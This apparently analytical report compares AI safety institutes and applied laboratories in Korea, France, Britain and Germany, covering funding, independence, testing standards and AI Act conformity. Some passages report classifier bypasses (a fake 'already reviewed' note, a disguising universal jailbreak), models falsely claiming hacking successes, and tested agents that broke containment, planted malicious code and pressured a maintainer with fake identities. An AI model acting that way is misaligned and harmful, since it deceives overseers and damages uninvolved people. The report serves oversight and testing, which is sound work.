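The Korea AI Safety Institute's official task is to study the risks of advanced AI and develop ways to evaluate them. It also builds datasets and software for these evaluations. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national attention. A model could help somebody develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

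The Korean institute started with eight people, all on loan from ETRI. Kim planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. The British institute already had about 130. The Asia Business Daily linked the staff shortage to the Korean institute's status as an ETRI affiliate and noted that British salaries reportedly reached 200 million won. Kim said the government had set aside money for deepfake countermeasures in 2025, which would pay for some early evaluations.

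At the opening, a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to work together on research, policy and evaluation. Its members include the technology companies Naver, Kakao and KT, and Seoul National University. The consortium was a quick way for an institute with eight employees to get help, but it also made the institute a partner of companies whose models it might test.

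Unlike its American counterpart, the institute has a basis in law. Under the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, the science minister must establish, designate or operate an AI safety institute (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). That wording seems to let the minister move the institute out of ETRI. The rules under the act also require safety measures for "high-performance" AI, with a computing threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has suspended fines for at least the first year, so a large developer would risk little under the act by ignoring the institute's advice.

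### Tests before and after release

For its first year and a half, the institute kept its evaluation results largely private. In June 2026 it decided to publish them gradually, with more detail on its tests of Korean and foreign models (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). By August it had evaluated 42 models, some of them for hacking ability.

None of the 42 evaluations took place before the model's release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* found that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the institute to receive a model early. The science ministry replied that public bodies very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and that Korea's institute had done so for Kakao's Kanana. By the ministry's count, Britain's only published examples were two joint projects with the United States, and several other countries had none. The ministry did not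 say whether it would create a channel for early access.

This defence is weak, because the same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model that the country's institute had received before release. The model completed a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. The American centre has also published evaluations of DeepSeek's models. The ministry would have done better to point out that publishing one Korean company's results by name is still useful to that company's customers, whatever other countries do.

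Testing after release can help buyers avoid a dangerous model, but it comes too late to stop one whose weights are already public. Korea might not need a new law to test models before release, because American developers give CAISI access under voluntary agreements. The obvious companies to start with would be Naver and Kakao, which already belong to the Korean institute's consortium. OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder to persuade, since a small institute has less to offer them than the American government does. Korea might get more from sharing results with the British and American institutes, with which it planned to sign cooperation agreements.

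Kim has begun to talk more about the public. In an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary, he said that people need somewhere to discuss the new worries that AI brings (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*). He also warned, in the quote used as the headline, that people who never use AI can become victims too. This risk is a better reason to have a safety institute than export competitiveness, because competition for customers does little to protect bystanders.

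### An evaluator whose host builds models

In August 2025 ETRI began work in a team led by NC AI, a Korean company, one of five teams that the science ministry had chosen to develop national foundation models. ETRI was the only government-funded research institute in the project, and by December the team was training a model with 100 billion parameters. ETRI also plans to develop Eagle, its own family of smaller language models, into a foundation model that handles images and sound as well as text, so it will remain a developer however the national project turns out.

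Being hosted by ETRI could bias the safety institute's work even if nobody falsifies a result. Suppose the institute finds that a model ETRI helped to build gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, while a competitor's model refuses. Publishing the comparison would embarrass ETRI. Any evaluators who are on loan from ETRI and expect to return there might run the test again, or describe the problem in milder language, without anyone asking them to.

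The safety institute is separate from ETRI in several ways. Kim came from outside ETRI, the institute has its own premises about 140 kilometres from ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon, and the AI Basic Act gives it a distinct purpose. Its safety assessment also seems to have had little direct effect on who won the national competition. According to *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), the second round gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' opinions, with no separate category for safety. This limits the damage a biased safety test could do to the competition, but it also raises doubts about the priority given to safety.

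Press criticism of the institute has focused on its small staff and its lack of early access to models, and its defenders have mostly responded to those points. Kim's general answer is that the institute exists to cooperate with companies. Putting the institute inside ETRI also made practical sense. A new agency would have spent months recruiting, whereas ETRI could lend the institute eight people immediately. Engineers who have trained a model also know a lot about how models fail.

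These are good reasons for ETRI to have started the institute, but weaker reasons for it to remain the host. Moving the institute out of ETRI would solve only part of the problem, because the science ministry sponsors the national models, funds the institutes and carries out the AI Basic Act. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before the Fukushima accident, when it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An easier safeguard would be to have another country's institute test any model that ETRI helps to build. This would extend an existing relationship, since Korea agreed in 2024 to study with Japan and Singapore how models answer the same question in different languages. The Korean institute could also commit in advance to publishing the same set of results for every model, which would make a missing result easy to notice.

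### The ISO/IEC 42119 standards

ETRI's most concrete contribution to AI safety may be its work on testing standards. On 3 November 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification for testing AI systems. ETRI had proposed the specification, which adapts and adds to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series of software-testing standards covering the terms, procedures, documents and techniques that testers use.

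Suppose a laboratory wants to test software that looks for tumours in X-rays. It starts with the risks, and if missed tumours would do more harm than false alarms, it puts more effort into testing for them. It then tests the data, checking, for example, that the labels are correct and that the training images did not all come from one hospital's scanner. Next, it tests whether the trained model performs acceptably in the setting where doctors will use it.

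The specification also describes types of test. In a bias test, the laboratory might compare how often the software misses tumours in men and in women. In an adversarial test, it makes small, deliberate changes to an image to see whether they make the model give a wrong answer. A drift test, run after release, checks for a decline in performance, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner. A conventional software tester could easily overlook such a decline, since ordinary code does not get worse in quite the same way when its surroundings change.

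The specification sets out procedures and types of test but not pass thresholds, so somebody still has to decide, for example, how many missed tumours are acceptable. Fraunhofer's catalogue leaves that decision to the developer. ETRI expects laboratories to use the specification in official conformity assessment and says it is the kind of standard that the Korean and European AI laws require. That claim is overstated for Europe, because CEN and CENELEC are writing their own standards for the AI Act.

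Jeon Jong-hong of ETRI and Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting co-edited the specification. The work took more than five years, beginning before ChatGPT existed, and grew out of two medical device projects supported by Korea's food and drug safety ministry. It shows how well an institute can use project money when its researchers expand a narrow commission into something more general. The government now wants to restrict ministry commissions of this kind.

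The next part of the series, ISO/IEC 42119-7, is closer to the work of AI safety institutes. It will cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails, for example by trying to get a chatbot to bypass its safeguards or reveal private data. The document is meant to define terms, procedures and methods. Jeon is the editor. Work began in March 2025, with a target date of December 2027. Further parts will deal with generative AI and benchmarks.

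Red teaming is difficult to standardise because success depends on the testers' imagination, and two competent teams can attack the same chatbot and find different faults. A standard can still require each team to keep records detailed enough for a second team to repeat the attacks that worked. A bigger problem is the gap of almost three years between the start and the target date, because any specific attacks in the text will probably be obsolete by then. The standard will stay useful longer if it concentrates on procedure and records.

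The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* lists the companies in ETRI's red-teaming consortium. Naver, Upstage and LG AI Research build models, while SelectStar sells evaluations of AI systems. STA, which employs Reid, began as an ETRI start-up and sells software testing. The developers may prefer a lenient procedure, and the testing companies one that takes many paid hours. ETRI has a stake too, since it edits the standard, builds models that testers could attack under it and hosts the country's official evaluator. The Building Research Establishment combined similar roles in British fire testing, with bad results. But ETRI cannot decide the standard's text alone, because other countries' delegations have a vote.

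## France's LNE and Europe's subsidised AI testing facilities

France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) maintains national measurement references, tests products for paying clients and certifies companies. It has worked on ways to evaluate AI systems since 2008. LNE earns nearly 80% of its income itself, and what it can sell affects much of what it does. South Korea, by contrast, wants to free ETRI's researchers from having to seek contracts. LNE's AI research has grown while its sales of AI tests have stalled. It also belongs to INESIA, the French AI safety institute, and offers small companies AI tests at EU-subsidised prices.

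### A public laboratory with profit targets

LNE dates from 1901 and had 589 employees at the end of 2024, or about 1,000 with its subsidiaries. *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025), a report by two government inspectors, examines its finances and management. Commercial sales brought in €47 million in 2024, or 64% of LNE's operating income of €73.5 million. The figure of nearly 80% probably also counts research contracts, many of which come from public programmes. LNE's largest single contract is also public, with the Interior Ministry paying it about €2 million a year to check breathalysers.

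For about ten years, LNE's managers have managed its work by margin, the money left from a sale after costs, instead of by turnover. Each area has a target, and directors, unit heads and sales staff get bonuses based on the margins they achieve. The aim is for no commercial service to lose money and for public work to break even. This has worked well commercially. When energy costs jumped in 2023, LNE raised its prices by an average of 8% and lost almost no business.

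The profits help pay for public work that the state no longer fully funds. Government support for French metrology lost almost 20% of its real value between 2014 and 2024. In 2024 LNE moved €1.2 million from its commercial business to its public work. According to LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, the subsidy fell by another 7.2% the next year and the transfer rose to €2.9 million. LNE now relies on commercial income for part of its public mission, whereas at most applied institutes base funding is supposed to protect that mission from commercial pressure.

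LNE has still had to cut its work on standards committees. Under its agreement with the government for 2021–24, its experts were to spend 11,000 hours a year on this work. They spent 10,860 hours in 2022, 8,692 in 2023 and 7,585 in 2024. The agreement for 2025–29 lowers the target to 7,000 and allows for further changes if the subsidy doesn't keep up with inflation. LNE told its board that it was leaving the committees on toy safety, tobacco and fire resistance. The industry ministry accepted that LNE had to choose, but wanted to discuss such decisions beforehand.

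LNE also stopped testing toys and childcare products for the authorities that look for dangerous goods on the market. The tests lost money, and the authorities ordered very few of them. Keeping a laboratory idle would be wasteful, so the authorities share the blame. But LNE-LP Asia, a company that LNE half owns, still offers toy tests to manufacturers and importers. Businesses that pay for tests voluntarily are probably not the ones selling the most dangerous toys, so the testing LNE gave up may matter more for safety than the more profitable testing the group kept.

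AI has benefited from the same selectiveness. LNE prefers research projects in which others pay at least half the cost, so it has concentrated on fields with large public programmes, especially AI and quantum technology, which receive support from France 2030, the state's investment plan. LNE has also kept its place on the AI standards committees.

### Testing a robot before it meets anyone

If a company builds a robot to carry medicines along hospital corridors, LNE can test whether it will stop when somebody steps out of a doorway. LNE can run the test on the platforms of its AI laboratory, LE.IA. The first platform, LE.IA Simulation, has been running since 2023 and doesn't need a physical robot. The company's navigation software steers a model of the robot through a virtual hospital while engineers change the lighting, the width of the corridor or how fast people walk.

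Engineers can run several million variations and repeat any of them exactly, which helps them find out why the software failed. If the software gets through *n* randomly chosen scenarios without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is about 3/*n*. Three million runs without a collision would put that limit at about one in a million, which physical tests with a real robot could not show. But the calculation assumes that each danger is as common in the virtual hospital as in a real one.

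The simulation also leaves out the time that the robot's own computer needs to process what its sensors detect. If the robot moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Say the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and, when braking, slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. With no delay, it stops in 0.75 metres. If its computer takes 0.4 seconds to react, it needs 1.35 metres. If a person were one metre away, the software would pass a simulated test that left out the delay, but the actual robot would hit them.

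Engineers can find this fault at LE.IA Immersion, which opened in Trappes, near Paris, in May 2024. They put the real robot inside a 300° screen that shows the virtual hospital. A motion-capture system tracks the robot so that its digital twin makes the same movements in the simulator, and the scene changes as it would in a real corridor. The test now includes the robot's computer, battery and actual reaction time, while the person it might run into is still virtual.

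Some tests have to be physical because the simulation could be inaccurate, for example about how much a wet floor lengthens the braking distance. LNE has designed a third platform, LE.IA Action, with rough ground, mazes, door handles and a climate chamber. The design is partly modelled on NIST's equipment for testing robots. When de Mercey and Pillet wrote, the platform's launch was still some years away.

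These tests are better than a checklist because another laboratory with the same scenarios could repeat them, but they are expensive to set up. The immersion platform cost about €1.5 million, and an EU programme paid for roughly half.

### Plenty of research, few customers

LNE's AI research brought in €1.153 million in 2024, €120,000 more than the year before, from 19 contracts averaging about €61,000 each. This total is little more than half of what LNE earns from checking breathalysers.

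Its commercial AI work stalled in the same year because some public contracts ended and nothing replaced them. LNE admitted to de Mercey and Pillet that the market had not materialised and that it got more requests from public authorities than from companies. The inspectors blamed uncertainty over the AI Act, particularly among small firms. This is surely part of the reason, since a company that doesn't know which evidence the law will require risks paying for the wrong test. But LNE's prices are also relatively high, and many companies never have to order an outside test under the AI Act.

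LNE's activity report for 2025 shows little sign of a recovery. Income from research contracts of all kinds reached a record €7.4 million, but the report gives no separate figure for AI. Revenue from testing of all kinds fell by 10% to about €10 million, which LNE attributes to a slowdown in industrial development. Most of the AI work in the report is backed by a public body. For example, LNE is developing tools for the national authorities that will check AI products on the market, and it joined a group of evaluators that supports the EU's AI Office.

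That last project could be important, since an authority that can test products itself doesn't have to rely on what the seller submits. But the authorities would have to use the tools, and LNE's experience with toys suggests they might not.

Legal requirements can increase demand for certification, as another part of the group has found. In February 2025 a French law made outside certification compulsory for cash-register software, to prevent tax fraud. Until then, publishers could declare that their own products complied. Within months, this business had grown markedly at BYCYB, a cybersecurity company that LNE set up with a private partner.

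### What the AI Act requires of outside assessors

The AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Developers of both will have to manage risks, check their data, document their systems and show that they are accurate and robust.

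The duties for the first group were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that depended on when the technical standards were ready. In May 2026 EU negotiators chose fixed dates instead. The new date for the Annex III group is 2 December 2027, according to France's financial supervisor (ACPR, 2026). For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

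Even then, most of the systems in Annex III will not need an outside assessment. In seven of the eight areas, developers can assess their own systems. The developer of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, can check its own compliance, sign a declaration and put the product on the market. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a developer needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the official standards. Demand for outside assessment of biometric systems could therefore shrink once the standards are finished.

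AI in regulated products follows the procedure that already exists for the product. If a program that detects tumours needs a notified body under the law on medical devices, that body also has to consider the AI Act's requirements. These assessments will probably be the most dependable source of work, and they favour organisations that already certify the products. LNE owns one, GMED, a notified body for medical devices.

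Under the AI Act, a notified body may not help to design the systems it assesses, or give advice that compromises its judgement. This matters for LNE, which sells companies help with test plans and with understanding the law. The Building Research Establishment got into trouble partly because it coached a client whose product it tested. LNE would need to keep its advisers out of any assessment of a system they had advised on, including an assessment by GMED.

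De Mercey and Pillet found that LNE's ethics committee, which deals with conflicts of interest, advises the director general and doesn't really report to the board. They recommended placing it under the board, as a previous inspection had in 2019. The committee may have to object to a profitable contract, so it should not depend on the director general, who is responsible for the profits.

There is a good argument for letting most developers assess themselves, because outside assessment costs money, qualified assessors are scarce, and a long queue would keep useful products off the market. But self-assessment means that nobody outside the developer has to look at the evidence before employers start using a hiring program. It also means that LNE has to sell most of its AI tests as an optional extra, much as MISSION KI's voluntary standard depends on customers asking for it.

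Postponing the duties weakens demand further. A company that had its system tested in 2026 would probably have to repeat much of the work after updating it, so it makes sense to wait until shortly before the deadline. Meanwhile, the laboratory has to pay for its equipment. If LNE had expected €500,000 a year (an invented figure) from tests for Annex III systems, the 16-month delay would cost it about €670,000 in revenue.

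GMED has already been through something similar. The EU extended the transition to its new rules on medical devices and then began to simplify them, and some manufacturers put off certification by several years. LNE reports that this made it hard for notified bodies to plan their work. Still, turnover at GMED's French company fell by only about 3% in 2025, from €31.6 million to €30.6 million. GMED has many established clients who will eventually need a certificate, whereas LNE's AI laboratory has few commercial clients and most of those it hopes to win may never need one.

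The delay has some justification, because tests carried out before the standards exist might measure the wrong things. Fixed dates are also much easier to plan for than a date that depends on a committee. But laboratories may respond to weak demand by training fewer assessors, and the resulting shortage could then become a reason for another delay. A shortage of notified bodies was one of the EU's reasons for extending its deadlines for medical devices.

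### Tests at a discount

The EU has tried to create some of this demand early through its Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), which are networks of laboratories and test sites where companies can try out AI products in realistic conditions. The four networks cover health, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities, and LNE belongs to all except the manufacturing one. The EU and national funders share the cost of each network, roughly €40–60 million over five years.

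Companies find services through a common portal. Small companies based in Europe may qualify for a subsidy, which LNE deducts from the price. LNE can test a system, review its documents against the AI Act or help plan an evaluation.

It also offers certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. agrifoodTEF's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001* describes the procedure. LNE reviews the company's documents and audits the company, and a committee reads the results before LNE decides whether to certify it. Auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company has to renew the certificate after three years. The listing gives an email address but no price. The certificate shows that a maker of weeding robots, for example, has sensible procedures for managing AI, but not that its robots can tell a farm worker from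 a weed.

Median Technologies, a French company, used the health network for something closer to a product test of eyonis, its program that looks for lung cancer in scans. LNE first reviewed how the company had designed and documented the system, and reported on how mature its processes were. It then wrote a plan specifying the task, the data and the measures of success, tested the program's two most critical functions, and compared the results with Median's own. Median's head of regulatory affairs says in LNE's activity report that this made the company's results more credible and that LNE's experts suggested ideas the company had not considered.

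LNE presumably chose a satisfied client to interview, but the case shows what a small company can get from an applied institute. It also shows why the choice of success measure matters. The same report gives eyonis a sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) of 93.3% and a specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) of 92.4%, and says there are very few false positives. Suppose these rates apply to each patient, and that 100 of every 10,000 people screened have cancer. The program would find 93 of the cancers, but it would also raise a false alarm for about 750 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct. That may be acceptable for a first check that a radiologist follows up, but a hospital needs to know it when deciding how many radiologists to employ.

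It is harder to say whether the TEFs are worth their cost. LNE's activity report doesn't give the number of companies that have used its TEF services, and client satisfaction doesn't show what would have happened without the subsidy. Suppose a test costs €30,000 and a start-up would pay at most €18,000 for it. A 50% discount cuts the price to €15,000, so the start-up buys a test it would otherwise have skipped. If another company would have paid the full price anyway, the subsidy saves it €15,000 but produces no additional testing. A proper evaluation would estimate how many clients are of each kind and how many changed their products because of the results.

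The subsidies are also due to end soon after the Annex III duties begin. The TEFs started in January 2023 with five years of funding, which would have covered the first 17 months of the duties under the original schedule but covers only about a month under the new one. Unless the funders extend the programme, the discounts will end just as many small companies are learning what they have to prove to comply.

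### An institute made of other institutes

The French government launched INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. INESIA brings together staff from LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government office of data specialists that supports digital regulators. The government did not create a new legal body for it. The SGDSN, which coordinates national security for the prime minister, steers INESIA with the DGE, the economy ministry's business directorate, which also supervises LNE.

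INESIA's tasks are to evaluate how well and how reliably AI models work, make advanced models secure, and support regulation (LNE, 2025). Its four members already had researchers, so INESIA did not have to spend a year recruiting and could represent France in the international network of AI safety institutes straight away.

INESIA was slower to begin work of its own. In early 2025, LNE was still waiting for the SGDSN and the DGE to send a roadmap. INESIA's funding was to come from existing France 2030 programmes, notably an unspent €36 million for a "grand challenge" on AI evaluation. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria launched a €13.5 million programme in September to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems.

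LNE's contribution to INESIA has mostly concerned language. It worked on an open leaderboard that compares how well language models handle French and French culture, and took part in the international network's study of testing in ten languages. Multilingual testing is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. LNE also helped with an analysis of cyber risks to AI systems, which 19 countries signed (ANSSI, 2025).

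INESIA presented its work on national security at a public event on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) treats this work as the first INESIA published, although the French leaderboard came earlier. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive biological and chemical knowledge, and the manipulation of public debate.

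The main publication was a technical report on AI and hacking. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) describes tests in which models looked for flaws in the Linux kernel and took control of the fans in a replica of a road tunnel. The models also reported successes they had not achieved. An evaluator who relied on a model's own account would therefore overestimate what it could do, but anyone can see whether the fans in a replica have stopped.

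ANSSI, Inria and PEReN wrote the report, and LNE is not a named author. That makes sense for a report on hacking, ANSSI's speciality. But LNE knows more than the other members about measurement uncertainty and making tests repeatable, and expertise in both would be useful for a report on capability tests.

On the same day, ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and the data protection authority CNIL released PANAME, a free tool that attacks a model to find out whether it has memorised personal data. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it reproduce such data. A company that has trained a model on its customers' emails can use PANAME to look for such leaks without hiring a laboratory. Free software is a good way to get a test into use, but an institute with margin targets has little reason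 to produce it unless a ministry or a research programme pays for it.

INESIA plans to improve its methods in 2027, follow AI incidents and work more closely with its foreign counterparts. LNE could do much of this, but frontier developers are not paying it to do so, and its subsidy is shrinking. If the government wants LNE to test frontier models regularly, it will have to fund most of that work.

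## Britain and Germany set up AI safety institutes outside the applied institutes

France assembled its AI safety institute from existing organisations, including the measurement laboratory LNE. Britain could have done the same with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), and Germany with Fraunhofer and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Instead, Britain set up a new body inside a ministry, the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test frontier models, and Germany has started its institute with staff from a cybersecurity office and a network regulator.

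Britain and Germany probably set up separate institutes for practical reasons. Testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power, sometimes secret information, and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Applied institutes often have to follow public pay rules and earn much of their income from customers, while the main customer for tests of dangerous capabilities is the state. Britain has since given NPL the much smaller job of improving the methods that commercial testers use.

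### A research team inside the government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that Britain set up in 2023. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A reorganisation in 2026 created a new ministry for business, innovation, science and trade, and the AI minister now works there and in the Cabinet Office. AISI's website still named the old ministry at the end of November.

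AISI has about £66 million a year and priority access to computing power, according to Pralle and colleagues. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards. Spread over four years, that would raise the annual budget by almost half.

The institute also pays more than the rest of the civil service by adding a technical allowance to the normal salary. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 in total. Frontier developers can pay several times as much, so AISI still depends on people who want to work for the public, but the allowance makes the loss of income small enough for some of them to accept. By October 2026 AISI had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan,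 2026).

AISI needs computing power even to test models it can use without a developer's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one as an agent hundreds of times, for hours at a stretch, takes expensive machines. AISI used such tests to compare the hacking abilities of open and closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives a government a rough idea of how long it has to prepare, once a dangerous ability appears in closed models, before anyone can download it.

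Being inside the government also gives AISI unusually easy access to the prime minister, which the Building Research Establishment did not have when it reported on flammable cladding. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, and has since become AISI's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). At the end of November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

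The disadvantage is that AISI has little formal protection from the government it serves. A minister who wants to promote British AI could cut its budget or discourage an awkward publication without changing any law. There is no sign of this so far, and the current government seems to want AISI's warnings to be heard. But the Treasury's October package also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will get £100 million from the state and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI itself doesn't receive the credits, but help on this scale gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with both developers.

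### Findings that developers acted on

The best public examples of AISI's influence on developers come from the developers. In September 2025 Anthropic described working with testers from the British and American institutes on its classifiers, programs that read a conversation with a model and block it if it looks dangerous. The testers found that they could get a harmful request past an early version by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed the flaw.

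The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden questions. The method disguised the harmful parts of the conversation so that the classifier didn't recognise them. Anthropic concluded that similar disguises would work even if it blocked this one, so it redesigned the system of safeguards.

OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. Some reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or trained its classifiers. OpenAI had given the testers access to unreleased safeguards and to versions of its models that didn't refuse requests, which made the weaknesses much easier to find.

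These are real improvements that would be hard to get from a laboratory that only tested finished products. They also fit the developers' interests, since neither company wants criminals to get round its safeguards. It's harder to say what happens when a finding would delay a profitable release. Companies decide which of their responses to describe. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that they can mention government testing in their reports without disclosing the results or whether the institute thought the response was good enough.

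British MPs have reached a similar conclusion. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI but warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action by a company whose own assessment differs from the government's. The committee lists the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

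Such a power would be difficult to use, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but a developer might then release it there later than elsewhere. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This suggests that the US government has some influence over what AISI can test, which an Act of Parliament would not change.

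The government is still relying on persuasion. In a statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office offers AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. Having several kinds of client makes AISI look a little more like an applied institute, although none of them has to pay.

### Keeping a test inside the laboratory

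In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. Wählisch reports that, in the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, and nobody was actively monitoring its actions.

The agent had internet access for a good reason, since an agent without it may seem less capable than it is. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test. When the Building Research Establishment burned a wall of cladding, its staff watched the fire and had a rule for putting it out. An AI test also needs monitoring and a rule for stopping it, as well as a technical barrier that lets the agent reach only the sites it needs. Monitoring every run takes staff or reliable software, so a budget for testing dangerous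 models should include that cost from the start.

AISI noticed the problem itself, disclosed it and set out to change its procedures. Developers have had trouble with containment too. According to a letter from the chair of a parliamentary committee, agents at OpenAI escaped their test limits the same month and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Applied institutes have long run hazardous experiments under written safety rules, and AISI could learn from their experience.

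### The National Physical Laboratory's share

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), in Teddington, west London, is Britain's national measurement institute. It keeps the country's most accurate clocks and other reference standards, and has tested face recognition for the police to measure how performance differs between demographic groups. The state founded NPL in 1900 and, unlike the Transport Research Laboratory and the Building Research Establishment, never sold it. But in 1995 the government handed its management to Serco, an outsourcing company.

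The contract with Serco ended in 2014, and the government took over NPL's operating company at the start of 2015. Ministers wanted closer links with universities, and the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey became partners. NPL is now a state-owned company that works under contract for ministries and businesses.

In January 2026 the British government announced that NPL would run a new Centre for AI Measurement. The contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026. That is about £2.6 million a year, or 4% of AISI's annual budget before the new money.

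The ministry awarded the contract without competition, arguing that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could reasonably do the work. This argument is convincing for the research on measurement, because Britain has only one national measurement institute. It is less convincing for other parts of the contract, such as helping companies develop new services and organising the exchange of knowledge. A university, or one of Britain's many standards and testing organisations, could have bid for those.

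The Centre's customers are mostly firms that sell AI assurance, which is evidence that an AI system is safe and works as claimed. Suppose a hospital pays one of these firms to test a chatbot meant to answer patients' questions about their medicines, and the firm finds that 12% of the chatbot's answers to 1,000 questions are wrong. This figure has a standard uncertainty of about 1 percentage point due to chance in the choice of questions. If the firm counted only that source of uncertainty, it would report 12%, give or take 2 points.

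A measurement scientist would look for other sources of error. In this invented example, rewording the questions typically changes the result by 2 points, and using a different group of doctors to mark the answers changes it by 1 point. If these effects are independent, the combined uncertainty *u* is

*u* = √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 points

and the range widens to about 5 points either way. If another firm reports 9% for a rival chatbot, the hospital can't conclude that the rival is better. Asking 4,000 questions instead of 1,000 would hardly help, because it would reduce only the first source of error and bring *u* down to about 2.3. The firm would do better to agree with others on how to word the questions.

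A small assurance firm has little reason to pay for this work, since its competitors would benefit as much as it would. The work is also useful to AISI, whose results depend just as much on prompts, tools and scoring. The Centre's contract includes a focus on "highly capable AI systems", so the government did not intend the Centre to leave frontier models entirely to AISI.

The division of labour is still sensible. AISI gets privileged access to frontier models and tests them for dangerous abilities, but a hospital can't ask it to test a chatbot. The Centre develops general methods and helps firms apply them to products. Its £2.6 million a year wouldn't be enough to test an unreleased model from OpenAI.

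The boundary is less clear for standards. NPL is a founding partner of the AI Standards Hub, which aims to shape international standards for AI. But ministers have given AISI the lead on new international standards for frontier AI, and the prime minister has said that AISI will publish details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI knows the models better, but NPL knows how to write a procedure that laboratories in different countries can repeat, so it would be a waste if NPL saw the proposals only after they were published.

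The Centre also has to be careful with the firms it supports, because its contract covers both developing new assurance products and validating them. Staff who have spent six months helping a company design a test will find it awkward to report that the test doesn't work. NPL's chief executive wants the Centre to become what NPL's announcement called "an independent national resource", so it should at least have different people validate the products.

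There is little published work to judge the Centre by yet. In March 2026, before the contract period began, Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* introduced an NPL report based on a 2025 meeting of experts. The report set out five principles, such as measuring the real effects of a whole AI system, not only the performance of its model. This is good advice, but testers need a procedure to follow it.

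The Centre officially launched on 10 November, seven months into the contract. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists talks on turning general frameworks into measurement protocols and using those protocols in practice, so the Centre's researchers seem to be working on the right problem. A deputy director of AISI was scheduled to discuss measurement science.

The government's targets for the Centre are not very demanding. It has to produce at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. It could meet both targets without improving any commercial tests. The government could measure progress better by giving several assurance firms the same AI system before and after they adopt the Centre's methods, and seeing whether their results become more similar. Four years is long enough to do this, and the comparison would cost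 little relative to the contract.

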